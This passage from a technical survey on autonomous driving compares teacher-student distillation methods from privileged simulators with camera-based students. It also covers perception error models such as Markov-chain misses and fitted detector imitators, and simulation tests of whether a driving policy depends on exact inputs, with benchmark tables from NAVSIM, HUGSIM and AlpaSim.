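|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 | 0.780 | 0.769 |
| Medium | 34 | 0.497 | 0.501 |
| Hard | 18 | 0.639 | 0.560 |
| Extreme | 18 | 0.185 | 0.150 |
| All | 88 | 0.520 | 0.490 |

The overall gap of 0.030 is small mainly because the largest tier shows no gap. In the hard tier, the student scores 12% lower than its teacher, and these 18 scenarios account for more than half of the overall gap. In the extreme tier, the teacher completes only 24% of the route on average, so there is little skill to lose.

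With so few scenarios, differences of a few hundredths may be chance. When the team trained on 60%, 80% and 100% of the frames, the score fell from 0.461 to 0.445, then rose to 0.490. The scores come from the team's own version of HD-Score, which rates the path the car actually drove, so they are not comparable with other HUGSIM results.

The camera student in *DriveZero* also trains only on recorded frames, about 100,000 scenes in its basic version. The loss compares its 64 proposed paths with the one DriveRL drove:

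L = smallest distance between any proposed path and DriveRL's path

Each label trains only the proposal closest to it, so one proposal can specialise in slowing down and another in driving on. This avoids the averaging that made the student in an earlier example pass every van at 48.5 km/h. The part of the network that predicts PDMS then has to choose between the proposals.

This part could learn some caution, because its training targets count collisions with any labelled pedestrian, including one the cameras could not detect. Suppose again that a pedestrian steps out from behind one van in twenty. A well-trained scorer gives the fast path a 95% chance of passing the collision test and the time-to-collision test. If everything else is perfect, the fast path's predicted score is

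0.95 × (5 + 5 × 0.95 + 2) / 12 = 0.93

The slow path passes every safety test, but it outscores the fast path only if it makes more than 83% as much progress. With these weights, the student would take the fast path, with a 5% chance of hitting someone, rather than lose a fifth of its progress.

On the first version of NAVSIM, DriveZero scored 94.8 from cameras, and DriveRL scored 95.8 from exact inputs. The components differ more than the totals:

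| Component | DriveRL, exact inputs | DriveZero, cameras |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 99.8 | 99.0 |
| On the road | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Time to collision | 99.1 | 96.0 |
| Progress | 91.5 | 93.1 |
| Comfort | 99.0 | 100 |
| PDMS | 95.8 | 94.8 |

The student falls 1.0 point short of a perfect collision score, five times the teacher's shortfall of 0.2. On time to collision, the student's shortfall is more than four times the teacher's. The student's higher progress and comfort scores hide part of this loss.

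The cameras may not cause all of it. The student had to choose a path from one moment's images, while DriveRL produced its test paths by driving for four seconds in simulation. If the recorded traffic moved during those drives, as it does when DriveRL produces labels, DriveRL could react to a pedestrian who stepped out after two seconds.

On NAVSIM's second version, the student scored 51.5 and its teacher, DriveRL, scored 55.6. They tied at 84.1 in the first stage, which uses the recorded views. In the second stage, which uses views rendered from other positions, the student scored 60.8 and DriveRL 65.4. The student fell furthest behind in lane keeping, at 57.2 against 73.8. It may have struggled because it never practised away from the recorded path. Flaws in the rendered images may also have contributed, since they affect the student's camera input but not the teacher's boxes.

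Adding 237,000 simulated scenes to the training data raised the student's score on this second version to 57.1, above its teacher's. The student can outscore its teacher because it learns to choose paths by the components of PDMS as well as by imitation, and because it loses far fewer points than DriveRL for abrupt changes between successive plans. The gap between teacher and student therefore does not measure how much information the cameras miss.

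Xiaomi EV also compared sources of labels, using a smaller network without the simulated scenes:

| Labels | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Human drivers' recorded paths | 93.92 |
| DriveRL's paths | 93.61 |
| DriveRL's paths, with additional goals | 94.41 |

DriveRL's paths alone were slightly worse than the human ones. However, DriveRL can label the same scene again with a different goal, such as a right turn where the human driver went straight, while a recording contains only one path per scene. The gain thus comes from more varied labels, and the experiment gives no evidence that each label shows better driving.

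Human drivers also react only to what they can see from the driver's seat, so their paths probably contain less privileged information than DriveRL's. That might explain why the human labels did slightly better, but the difference of 0.31 points is too small to draw conclusions from.

### Letting the student drive during training

A student trained on recordings gets no practice correcting its own errors. OPTED, whose teacher learned in PufferDrive, addresses this with a version of DAgger that uses two simulators. The student drives from camera images through 20-second scenes in AlpaSim. At each moment, the software copies the positions of all road users into PufferDrive and places the teacher where the student's car is. The teacher drives on from there, and its path becomes the label for the student's current image.

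The student trains on its 512 most recent drives, 32 of them new in each round, with the loss

L = Σₖ αₖ × |student's waypoint k − teacher's waypoint k|

The weights α emphasise the waypoints that determine the next steering and speed commands. This loss adds up absolute distances, so when the same image has conflicting labels, predicting their median minimises the loss. In the van example, 95% of the labels show full speed, so the median path passes every van at full speed. Letting the student drive gives it practice in recovering from its own errors but does not remove this problem.

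Da Col and colleagues tested OPTED on a camera-only version of TransFuser and on VaVAM, a planner built on a video model. Both had already been trained on recorded driving. They compared OPTED with further training on human paths and with a method that lets the student drive but always uses a path back to the human's as the training target. Scores and collision rates are percentages for 441 new scenes.

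| Further training | TransFuser: scene score | At-fault collisions | VaVAM: scene score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 18.6 |
| Human paths | 12.8 | 26.0 | 25.2 | 12.8 |
| Student drives, labels lead back to human path | 32.9 | 17.1 | 30.7 | 11.0 |
| OPTED | 41.8 | 23.4 | 37.1 | 13.5 |

TransFuser's score rose by more than half, but its collision rate more than doubled, partly because of how AlpaSim counts collisions. The collision rate is the share of scenes with an at-fault collision, regardless of how far the car drove, and AlpaSim stops counting at the first violation. If a car leaves the road after three seconds, a collision at ten seconds isn't counted. OPTED nearly halved the number of scenes in which TransFuser left the road, so more of its drives lasted long enough to meet other traffic.

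Da Col and colleagues report that the distance between collisions is comparable before and after training. It would be exactly equal if the trained car drove 2.3 times as far per scene. They give no figure for this, but the distance per infraction, counting both collisions and leaving the road, rose from 0.23 to 0.43 kilometres. TransFuser has clearly learned to stay on the road, but there is no sign that it has become better at avoiding other road users.

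VaVAM's collision rate fell from 18.6% to 13.5%. But training on human paths reduced it slightly more, so the improvement may come mostly from adapting to rendered images.

Training TransFuser on human paths halved its score, although its planned paths moved much closer to the human ones. The average distance between them after three seconds fell from 4.34 to 0.60 metres, compared with 1.67 for OPTED. As in TerraTransfer, the model that imitated most closely on recorded frames drove poorly.

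OPTED's teacher scored 64.8 in AlpaSim when its paths were converted to the students' format, 23 and 28 points higher than its students. The team lists three possible causes for the gap: the different input, the different output, and the limited training, which updated only the students' final planning layers and made two passes over the scenes.

Its other experiments suggest that the output format matters a lot. The teacher normally outputs steering and acceleration, and it covered 1.75 kilometres per infraction that way. This fell to 0.78 when the software converted its driving into waypoints for a separate controller to follow. In a test in PufferDrive, where teacher and student had the same boxes as input, a student with the teacher's output format scored 93.0 against the teacher's 93.3, while a student that output waypoints scored 87.8.

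Changing only the controller raised VaVAM's score from 37.1 to 50.6. VaVAM does not receive the car's own speed, and it had mostly trained on slow city driving. On a fast road it sometimes planned a path that was much too slow, and the controller turned the implied braking into a swerve. The new controller limits braking and sideways acceleration together. The missing input was the car's speed, which every car measures, so this problem was unrelated to hidden objects.

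The team also tried two teachers with memory. These scored higher than the chosen teacher, which reacts only to the current situation (about 97 against 93). But their students drove only 66% and 56% as far per infraction as their teachers, while the chosen teacher's student drove 90% as far. Memory can thus also be a form of privileged information, because a student that receives only the current observation cannot reproduce decisions that depend on its teacher's memory.

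OPTED's main advantage is that it needs few practice drives. In the PufferDrive test, the student reached 95% of its teacher's score after 6,800 drives, while reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million. Fewer drives save time because camera images are slow to render. In one round for VaVAM, simulated driving took 524 seconds on eight graphics processors, while labelling and training took less than 20 seconds.

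*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gigapixel, an extension of PufferDrive that reduces the computation needed for rendering by drawing the scene from the driver's viewpoint with simple shapes. Road users are blocks, lane lines are flat strips, and traffic lights are small spheres. Gigapixel renders about 50,000 views per second on one graphics processor. The student controls every vehicle in the scene at once, and the teacher labels each vehicle's situation, so each simulated moment yields many training examples.

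The student then has to learn to drive on real images. The team paired camera images with Gigapixel drawings of the same moment and trained only the student's perception layers, with the loss

L = planning loss + λ × |features of the real image − features of the drawing|²

The planning loss compares the path planned from the real image with the path planned from the drawing. The planning layers stay fixed, which preserves what they learned in simulation.

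| Training of a single-path student | HUGSIM score |
|---|---|
| Imitation without letting the student drive | 18.6 |
| Student drives one car | 30.1 |
| Student drives all vehicles | 33.2 |
| The same, without the feature loss | 18.5 |
| The same, without the feature loss or fixed planning layers | 15.8 |

This is the clearest evidence that practice with the teacher's corrections helps, because the first two rows differ only in training method. The feature loss matters just as much, because without it almost all of the gain disappears when the student switches to real images. TerraTransfer's student similarly drove badly when it learned only from actions.

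The full student, which chooses among 64 paths, scored 38.5 on HUGSIM. The same network trained on human paths scored 35.7 overall but did better in the extreme tier, with 32.5 against 21.6. Rowe and colleagues found that it drove fast enough to outrun cars that were trying to hit it, while the full student gave way and got stuck. Despite its higher score in this tier, the human-trained network was the more dangerous driver, because it crashed at 5.3 metres per second on average, compared with 2.0 for the full student.

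Gigapixel's drawings hide a pedestrian who is behind a van, so the student trains with occlusion from the start. But the teacher still receives the pedestrian's position, which Rowe and colleagues name as a limitation. Da Col and colleagues name the same limitation for OPTED and suggest restricting the teacher in ways similar to LEAD.

DriveZero's basic version scored 39.4 on HUGSIM, slightly higher than the full Gigapixel student's 38.5, although it never drove during training. The two systems differ in their image networks, teachers and labels, so this result doesn't contradict Gigapixel's own comparison, but it does show that practice in a simulator isn't the only way to get a good score.

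### Matching a camera-based world model to a privileged one

In the methods so far, the student learns from its teacher's actions, paths or features. *Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the student learn from reward, using two world models. One receives exact bird's-eye masks from CARLA, and the other receives images from several cameras and motion sensor data, whereas Khanzada and Kwon's teacher and student received the same images.

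The privileged model trains first, along with a policy that drives on its predictions. The camera model then trains to match it:

L = β₁ × |e − ê|² + β₂ × KL(s ‖ ŝ) + β₃ × |h − ĥ|²

The symbols with hats belong to the camera model. The encoding e describes the current observation, and h is a running memory that mainly helps predict the car's own motion. The random variable s covers what other road users might do, such as braking suddenly. Another loss trains the camera model to reconstruct the bird's-eye masks, so it never has to predict whole images.

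Because s is random, the two models could predict different futures from the same start, and matching those futures would make no sense. Yang and colleagues therefore sample s once, from the camera model, and feed it to both models.

Finally, the camera policy learns by reinforcement learning on imagined sequences. Both models simulate each action, and the privileged model supplies the reward and the end-of-episode signal. The team found that learning these two signals from images harmed training, since nearly identical frames can have very different rewards, such as when a car is half a metre from an obstacle and when it is touching it. The camera policy also learns to copy the privileged policy's actions.

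For the pedestrian behind the van, these two sources of learning conflict. The reward can penalize the collision and so teach the camera policy to slow down near vans, but the copied actions come from a policy that slows down only when someone is there. The balance depends on how heavily the developer weights the copying. A developer worried about hidden pedestrians could reduce that weight or stop the copying late in training.

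The matching losses are also limited by what the camera cannot see. If the masks show a pedestrian hidden behind a van in 5% of cases, the camera model's best encoding under a squared loss is an average that includes a faint trace of a pedestrian behind every van. A policy trained on such encodings can learn to treat the trace as a warning. TerraTransfer's fixed planning layers were never trained on averaged features, so their response to the trace is harder to predict.

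Yang and colleagues report that Raw2Drive was the only end-to-end reinforcement-learning method on CARLA's harder second leaderboard and on Bench2Drive, and that it beat imitation methods by a large margin. Training took 64 GPU-days on H800s, or 40 if the developer already had a privileged model. A company could afford that, but it is far more than the ten hours on eight processors that TerraTransfer's student needed once its teacher existed.

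### Cues that the true state leaves out

The teacher's input lacks some things that cameras record. Boxes don't show indicators, brake lights or hand signals, and Xiong and colleagues list the last two among TerraTransfer's limitations. Rowe and colleagues add debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting to the list of missing inputs. A teacher without these inputs cannot demonstrate how to react to them.

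A student may still learn some of these cues by association. When the car ahead brakes, the teacher sees its exact speed drop and slows down. In a real recording, the brake lights are on at the same moment, so the student can learn to slow down when it sees them. This may even help the student, which has to estimate the other car's speed from images. But it cannot learn to react earlier than its teacher. If the driver ahead touches the brake before the car measurably slows, the label still shows the teacher driving on.

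Hand signals are worse because they don't change the boxes. Suppose a police officer waves traffic through a red light. The teacher receives only a red light and a person standing in the road, so it labels the scene "stop." The student's image shows the officer waving, but the student is trained on that label and learns to ignore the gesture.

Fixed planning layers make this harder to repair. In TerraTransfer, everything the camera detects has to pass through features that the teacher uses for roads and boxes. A lit brake light can influence the car only if the perception layers describe the other vehicle as already slowing down, and no existing feature represents an officer waving the car on.

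Human recordings do contain the right reaction, since the driver responded to the light or the gesture. TerraTransfer plans to add such cues by training on real driving data, and Rowe and colleagues also expect the best policies to combine self-play with human data. A developer who does this has to check that the student can still recover from errors, because further training on human paths halved TransFuser's score in AlpaSim.

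### Why a small gap can hide a dangerous habit

A student can score within a point or two of its teacher even if the missing information still matters, because hidden pedestrians are rare in most tests. If one scene in 500 contains a pedestrian who steps out from a hidden position, a test with 88 scenarios, like TerraTransfer's, has an 84% chance of containing no such scene. For the 441 scenes in OPTED's test, the chance is 41%.

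Even on a large test, this problem would barely change the average score. If the student hit all of these pedestrians and its teacher hit none, the student's average would fall by at most 0.2 points out of 100. The difference between DriveZero and DriveRL on NAVSIM's first version is five times that, so it could include several failures of that size or none. The extra collisions in DriveZero's results are therefore worth sorting by whether the other road user was visible in the student's images, which would show how many involve hidden objects.

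The teacher and student both pass empty vans at full speed, so the student appears to have copied the teacher perfectly until someone steps out.

TerraTransfer's teacher had little practice with pedestrians and cyclists, and the HUGSIM score counts collisions only with vehicles and the static background. The 0.030 gap on that test is therefore evidence about driving among cars, but almost no evidence about how the agent would respond to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

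## Training with realistic perception errors

A policy can also keep using boxes and lanes as input once it is in the car, where perception software supplies them instead of the simulator. Xiaomi's DriveRL works this way on test cars. Such a policy can still train at the speed of a vectorised simulator, but it has to train with the kinds of perception errors it will encounter on the road. The simulator therefore uses the true state to move objects and count collisions, and gives the policy a copy with errors added.

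A *perception error model* produces the copy. *PEM* (2023) defines it as an approximation of the sensors and the perception software together, which turns the true objects into the perceived ones:

perceived state = true state + error

*CoPEM* (2022) builds its model of perception errors from three parts: the conditions that affect perception, a detection model that determines whether an object appears in the output, and a probability distribution for errors in the object's position and other properties.

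The inputs that need errors during training depend on the car. Sisask and colleagues consider a perfect map realistic because their car will drive only in Tartu, so their simulator does not need lane errors. A car that detects lanes as it drives also needs to be trained with missing and misplaced lane lines.

### Random noise and random misses

The simplest error model adds a random number to each object's position in every frame and deletes some objects at random. Researchers still use versions of it. *REINS* (2026), a trajectory planning paper, added noise to the inputs of two planners on a simulated highway and, in a separate test, dropped 5% of frames. Noise equal to 10% of each input's standard deviation raised the collision rate from 5.67% to 8.14% for the paper's own planner and from 12.83% to 19.87% for the other. The tests did not include occlusion, map errors or tracking software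 that confuses two road users.

Training with noise drawn independently for each frame may teach a policy to leave wider margins, but a policy with memory can remove most of this noise by averaging over frames. If the reported position of a standing pedestrian is off by a random 0.5 metres in each frame, averaging 25 frames reduces the typical error to 0.1 metres. A real detector may put the pedestrian half a metre too far left in all 25 frames, for instance because the camera is slightly misaligned, and averaging doesn't remove that error.

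*Shift & Drift* (2026), which disturbed the car's motion rather than its perception, offers indirect evidence that lasting errors are harder to handle. Two planners trained by imitation lost about 10 more points on nuPlan when the disturbance carried over from one step to the next than when each step had a fresh one. One drifted out of its lane into oncoming traffic, while a planner trained by reinforcement learning stayed in the centre of its lane.

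### When misses persist

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If they have a lasting cause, such as dark clothes against a dark wall, that probability can be close to 20%. The miss rate is the same in both cases, so an engineer who checks only that rate can't distinguish them.

A policy should treat the two detectors very differently. In the earlier detector example, the penalty was 1 for slowing down and 100 for hitting a pedestrian, so slowing down is worthwhile when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1%. If a pedestrian is there in 10% of encounters and there are no false alarms, the probability after one frame without a detection is 2.2% with either detector. After two such frames, it is 0.4% if misses are independent, but still 2.2% if they persist. A policy trained on independent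 misses therefore learns to wait for the next frame and to drive on if that one has no detection either.

If this policy waits for five empty frames before driving on, missed pedestrians add only 0.0032 to its average penalty per encounter in training. On a road where misses persist across frames, they add 2, which is 625 times as much.

A simulator can produce lasting misses with a two-state Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. For each pedestrian, the chain is either in "detected" or in "missed". Suppose a miss continues into the next frame with probability 0.95, and a detected pedestrian becomes a missed one with probability 0.0125. The long-run miss rate is

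0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.05) = 20%

A miss now lasts 20 frames on average, or two seconds, and the probability of five misses in a row is 0.2 × 0.95⁴, or 16%. The change adds one parameter to the simulator and hardly any computing time.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an adaptive cruise control designed using a Markov chain for misses and random measurement noise. The paper derives a condition under which the average squared following error stays bounded despite the misses. The controller can respond differently in each state of the chain, which assumes that it knows when a measurement is missing. That is reasonable for a car it has been following for a minute, but if the detector has never reported a pedestrian, the controller has no sign that a measurement is missing.

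False detections can also persist. *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding* (2026), a paper on searching driving videos, simulates them by copying boxes from real objects, altering them slightly, and keeping each false box for one to five frames. It simulates misses by removing a continuous block of each object's detections. A driving simulator could use the same method. If false boxes in training never lasted longer than one frame, a policy could learn to ignore every box until it appeared twice, and it would then brake a frame late for real pedestrians.

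Many error models leave out false detections, which may be a serious omission. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) gave PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner for nuPlan, the objects that real camera detectors would report at 1,440 recorded moments. The planner's safety loss changed at 45 of those moments. With the unmatched detections removed, leaving only misses as errors, it changed at 6. But the study evaluated each moment separately, so it could not show how a miss that lasts for seconds leads to a collision.

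### Fitting an error model to a detector

Some misses persist because of the scene, since a pedestrian behind a van usually stays hidden for a while. Suppose one pedestrian in five is mostly hidden, and the detector misses these pedestrians in 96% of frames and the others in 1%. The overall miss rate is again 20%. The probability of five misses in a row is 0.2 × 0.96⁵, or 16%, even though each frame is a separate draw. An error model that accounts for occlusion can therefore produce lasting misses without a Markov chain.

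Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, fitted a model of this kind to a lidar detector in CARLA. They first ran the detector on simulated drives and matched its boxes to the true ones, frame by frame. For each road user, they recorded position, orientation, speed, rate of turn, size and the share of the object that was hidden. They estimated this share by sending out a small number of simulated laser rays. A small neural network then learned to predict, from these values, whether the detector would report the road user and where it would put the box. Training maximised

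Σ [log p(detected or missed) + d × log p(reported position)]

where d is 1 if the detector reported the road user and 0 otherwise. The network outputs probabilities, and the simulator draws an error from them at each step.

To test how closely the model reproduced the detector's effect on driving, the team used a scene in which the car ahead swerves into the next lane and reveals a parked car. They kept the planner the same and changed only its input.

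| Planner's input | Strongest braking, % of maximum | Time of strongest braking |
|---|---|---|
| Real detector | 100 | 13.5 s |
| Neural error model | 100 | 13.5 s |
| Simpler model of misses, exact positions | 52 | 15.8 s |
| Random noise, no misses | 38 | 19.0 s |
| True state | 9 | 19.9 s |

With the true state, the planner slowed down gently. With the detector, it reacted late to the parked car and braked as hard as it could. Random noise barely reproduced the detector's effect. With it, the car was on average 0.15 metres from its position with the true state and 4.9 metres from its position with the detector. The simpler model of misses failed for a different reason: it missed more objects than the detector did, but often not the same ones.

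In a larger test on CARLA's leaderboard routes, with a second detector, the planner had 60 collisions with vehicles when it used the detector, 63 with the error model and 23 with the true state. The real detector sometimes reported street furniture as an obstacle, which disrupted the planner, and the error model cannot produce such false detections. As a result, the planner completed 82% of the route on average with the detector, compared with 94% with the error model.

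An error model fitted to the drives the detector was trained on would produce too few misses. In the first test, the detector found 61% of objects in those drives and 48% in new ones. For real recordings, the developer also needs a reference that is better than the detector. Auto-labels can omit a pedestrian whom none of the car's sensors picked up, and the detector's miss is then absent from the data used to fit the error model. Krajewski and colleagues, whose work Sadeghi and colleagues cite, used drones as reference sensors. A drone can film areas hidden from the car, such as the far side of a parked van.

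Even a well-fitted model may produce misses that are too short. Sadeghi and colleagues' network treats each frame separately, so it models a lasting cause that isn't among its inputs, such as dark clothes, as independent noise in each frame. A developer can check for this by comparing how long misses last in the model's output and in the detector's, at similar distances and levels of occlusion. A Markov chain can add the missing persistence. Later error models, such as *EMPERROR* (2024), generate the perceived scene with larger networks, mainly to test planners.

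### Training planners on real and imitated detections

Sadeghi and colleagues built their model for testing. In *Perception Imitation*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2023) also trained planners on theirs. Their experiment is still one of the most direct comparisons of training inputs.

Ju and colleagues' imitator is an object detector that takes a top-down map of the road and vehicles as input instead of sensor data. One layer of the map marks the areas that the lidar cannot reach. The network learns to output the boxes that the real detector produced for the same scene, including boxes where there was no object, so it can imitate false detections as well as misses. One part of its training loss compares individual boxes with the detector's, and another compares the overall distribution of boxes and errors. They trained the imitator only on scenes that the detector had not trained on.

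One simple approach is to add random noise to the labeled boxes and delete some at the detector's average miss rate. In a test on real recordings from the nuScenes dataset, only 3% of the resulting boxes overlapped well enough with a box from the detector PointPillar, compared with 41% of the unmodified boxes. By this measure, labels with random errors imitated the detector worse than labels with no errors, partly because small changes in a box's angle spoil the overlap.

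The planners in the driving test trained with PPO on a ring road in CARLA, with randomly placed vehicles as obstacles. Each trained on exact labels, a real detector's output or an imitation of that output, and all were tested on the real detector's output. The table gives the average reward over 500 drives, where the reward corresponds to the distance driven before a collision.

| Detector | Exact labels | Detector's output | Imitation | Older imitation method |
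|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | 209 | 267 | 237 | 104 |
| PV-RCNN | 212 | 290 | 247 | 124 |
| CenterPoint | 217 | 273 | 271 | 112 |

Training on the detector's own output increased the distance driven by 26% to 37%. Training on the new imitation achieved almost half of that gain for two of the detectors and nearly all of it for CenterPoint. Planners trained on the older imitation drove only about half as far as those trained on exact labels. Ju and colleagues suspect that these planners did not finish learning, so unstable training may explain the result more than unrealistic errors do. A developer should compare a policy trained on simulated errors with one trained on exact labels before assuming that the errors helped.

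PV-RCNN found 98% of the objects in CARLA, the most of the three detectors, yet planners gained the most from training on its output. A high detection rate is therefore a poor reason to skip training on a detector's output. The evidence is limited, however, because the road was simple, the detectors had trained on CARLA's own data, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs.

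### Recorded outputs of the real system

The most realistic errors come from the car's own perception software. *NeuralParker* (2026) trained a parking planner by reinforcement learning on detections recorded by automated delivery vehicles in Beijing. Each training episode began with one recorded set of obstacles, and the policy received the ten nearest as five-cornered polygons. The evaluation also used recorded perception, but the planned paths were driven in simulation. DriveRL similarly mixed recorded outputs from the test cars into its training for ordinary traffic.

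Recordings of real perception output contain false detections and lasting misses without anyone having to model them, but those errors depend on where the recorded car was. Suppose a van hid a pedestrian from the recorded car. If the policy drives a metre further to the left, its sensors might detect the pedestrian, but the recording still contains none. This mismatch probably matters less in a parking area, where vehicles move slowly and many obstacles stand still, than at a junction.

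Recorded detections also lack the true state, so the developer has to compute the reward from another source, such as auto-labels of the same drives. A reasonable approach is to replay the recorded detections while the policy stays close to the recorded drive and switch to a fitted error model when it moves away.

### Telling the policy that its perception is unreliable

Perception software can often estimate how reliable its output is. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tested whether a policy benefits from this information. They trained one agent with correct perception, one with faulty perception, and one with faulty perception and information about the faults. They did not train a fourth with correct perception and this information, because the information would never change and the agent could learn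 nothing from it.

The task was to drive 150 metres along a straight road in CARLA as fast as possible without a collision, behind two cars that braked periodically. The agent could only accelerate or brake. It received its own speed and similar values, along with a coarse 4-by-25-pixel picture of the road from above. Each fault removed the nearest car ahead, both cars ahead, the car behind, or all of them from this picture. Faults lasted 50 to 400 simulation steps, so the misses were persistent. The informed agent also received four digits indicating which fault was present.

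Each agent trained with PPO for two million steps. The table shows the results of 60 test drives in which perception switched at random between correct and faulty.

| Training | Drives finished | Average distance | Average steps | Steps spent braking | Gap to the car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct perception | 0% | 53 m | 552 | 22% | 23 m |
| Faulty, not informed | 58% | 133 m | 3,818 | 70% | 38 m |
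| Faulty, informed | 33% | 116 m | 2,516 | 57% | 29 m |

The agent trained on correct perception completed 85% of its drives when perception was correct but none when it was faulty. Training with faults clearly helped, but it reduced completion under correct perception to 70% for the uninformed agent and 60% for the informed one.

Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed agent adapts to the situation and is generally faster while accounting for risks. It covered about a third more distance per step than the uninformed agent and kept a shorter gap, but it was not safer. It finished far fewer drives, and most of its failures were probably collisions, since a drive that runs out of time lasts 7,500 steps.

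The informed agent also earned 16% less reward than the uninformed one in the mixed test. Extra information cannot make the best possible policy worse, because a policy can always ignore it. The result therefore suggests that the agent had not learned to use the information properly, and longer training might reverse it. With only one trained agent per condition, chance in training could also explain the difference.

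The agent also had far better information than a real car would have. The digits identified exactly which vehicles were missing from its input. Since there were always two cars ahead at the start, being told that both were missing was almost the same as being told that they were there. A real detector may report low confidence in a box, but when it misses a pedestrian completely, it produces no box and therefore no confidence score.

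### Too much noise, and a detector that changes

The same study shows how faulty perception can make an agent too cautious. When all other vehicles were missing from the picture for a whole drive, the uninformed agent braked in 95% of steps and covered only 46 metres in almost the full time allowed. Every training drive started behind two cars, so the agent had probably learned to treat an empty picture as a sign of failed perception. On a real road, an empty picture often means an empty road, and a policy that brakes in response would hardly move. Training therefore needs many truly empty scenes, in realistic proportion to those in which the detector missed something.

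Simulating error rates that are too high has a similar effect. In the earlier detector example, a policy trained for the 80% detector would still slow down every time even if the car had the 95% one. This excess caution makes trips slower and less comfortable, but simulating too good a detector leads to collisions, so a developer who is unsure of the miss rate has reason to err moderately on the high side.

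*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) found the same trade-off when it varied the properties of a simulated racing car. Moderate variation made the policy more robust, while too much led to conservative driving and worse performance. Training against the worst possible errors is a more extreme version of this approach. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes work by He and colleagues in which an attacker searches for the observation errors most likely to cause a collision, and the agent learns to withstand them, but the paper favours modelling the whole range of errors that could cause failures. For ordinary training, the frequency of these errors matters too, because if every van in training hides a missed pedestrian, the policy will learn to slow down for all vans.

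Even an accurate error model goes out of date when the perception system changes. A new detector may miss fewer pedestrians but miss them for longer, or report more false ones, so a policy tuned to the old errors can drive worse even when the new detector is better overall. Ju and colleagues note that even detectors with the same design can behave slightly differently after separate training runs. Changing the camera can also matter. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) ran a released camera planner on a new vehicle and converted the front camera's images to look like those from the camera used in training. This raised the planner's score from 0.623 to 0.691 without any change to the planner itself.

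A developer can fit error models to several detectors and pick one at random for each training episode. The policy then relies less on the quirks of any one detector, though too wide a range brings back the excess caution. Storing the raw camera and lidar recordings along with the detections also helps. After updating the detector, the developer can run it on the old recordings, refit the error model, and continue training the policy in the vectorised simulator before the new software reaches the car. If the sensors have changed, the developer needs new recordings.

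## Testing in simulation whether the agent depends on missing signals

A simulator can repeat a scene with the same traffic and change only the policy's inputs. Before any road test, a developer can use this to check whether a policy drives well only because it has information the car will lack. Swapping the inputs shows whether the policy has this problem, and three further tests help find its cause.

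### Replacing exact inputs with perceived ones

The developer runs the finished policy through a fixed set of scenes with the simulator's exact boxes, lanes and signals, then runs it through the same scenes with the output of the car's perception software, or of a fitted error model if the simulator renders no images. The policy, controller and random seeds stay the same.

The navigation goal also needs replacing if it came from a recording. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that the released version of LatentDriver, a learned planner, was trained on routes taken from recorded drives. Any memory the agent keeps must also be reset for each run. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* uses a new copy of the PDM-Closed planner for every type of input, because PDM-Closed carries information from one step to the next.

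The test is positive if the policy has more collisions or makes less progress on perceived inputs than on ground truth. The effect varies a lot between planners. In the same study, the choice of input changed PDM-Closed's collision loss at 24 of 1,440 recorded moments, but changed the collision loss of IDM, a simple car-following planner, at only one.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested sixteen hand-written planners on both ground truth and perception output, though in different simulators. On nuPlan, with exact boxes and a map, the best planner scored 90.0, and one that combines a path search called hybrid A* with trajectory optimisation scored 81.6. On HUGSIM, where all sixteen used detections and road masks from UniAD, a camera-based driving network, the nuPlan winner scored 34.9 and the hybrid A* planner 41.8. Perception may not be the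 only reason the order reversed, since nuPlan penalises driving in the oncoming lane and HUGSIM does not.

UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 of the HUGSIM runs. In 31 of these scenes, the best hand-written planner completed the route with the same perception software, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. This is reasonable but not certain, because a car that drives differently also records different images. In another 131 scenes, both planners hit a car. Look did not run the planners on the simulator's true boxes, so these crashes could be due to perception, planning or both.

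A drop in the score does not prove that the policy depends on exact inputs in a way that better training could fix, because any driver does worse with less information. The perception software may also make more errors on rendered images than on real ones, which a developer can check by running it on real and rendered images of the same recorded moment.

A third possibility is that the agent scores lower because the new input is unfamiliar. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gave several planners the actual future movements of other road users instead of predicted ones. None improved significantly, and two did worse on interPlan, a benchmark of rarer situations. If a more accurate input can lower a score, some of the loss after switching to detections may come from the change itself.

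### Degrading one signal at a time

If the swap lowers the score, the developer can return to exact inputs and replace a single signal with its perceived version. The reverse test, restoring one exact signal while the rest stay perceived, is also useful because errors can interact. A policy may handle either a wrong speed or a misplaced lane but fail when both occur together.

| Signal | Change to the input | Sign of dependence |
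|---|---|---|
| Velocity | use the tracker's estimate, which is poor for newly detected objects | late braking for cars that have just appeared |
| Hidden road users | remove everyone the sensors could not detect | collisions with people who step out |
| Traffic lights | delay the colour, mark it unknown or assign the wrong light | running red lights, stopping at green ones |
| Lane geometry | use detected lanes, with gaps and shifts | drifting, leaving the road |

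*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2025) reports 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection in front of five others that had the right of way. About half the runs had only ordinary sensor errors, and the others added one of six faults. Missed vehicles multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, a blind region by 4.9, rotated positions by 2.5, phantom vehicles by 2.2, and a delay of roughly 0.3 or 0.6 seconds by 1.8. Scaling all distances by a random factor had no significant effect, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.7, which doesn't rule out a large one.

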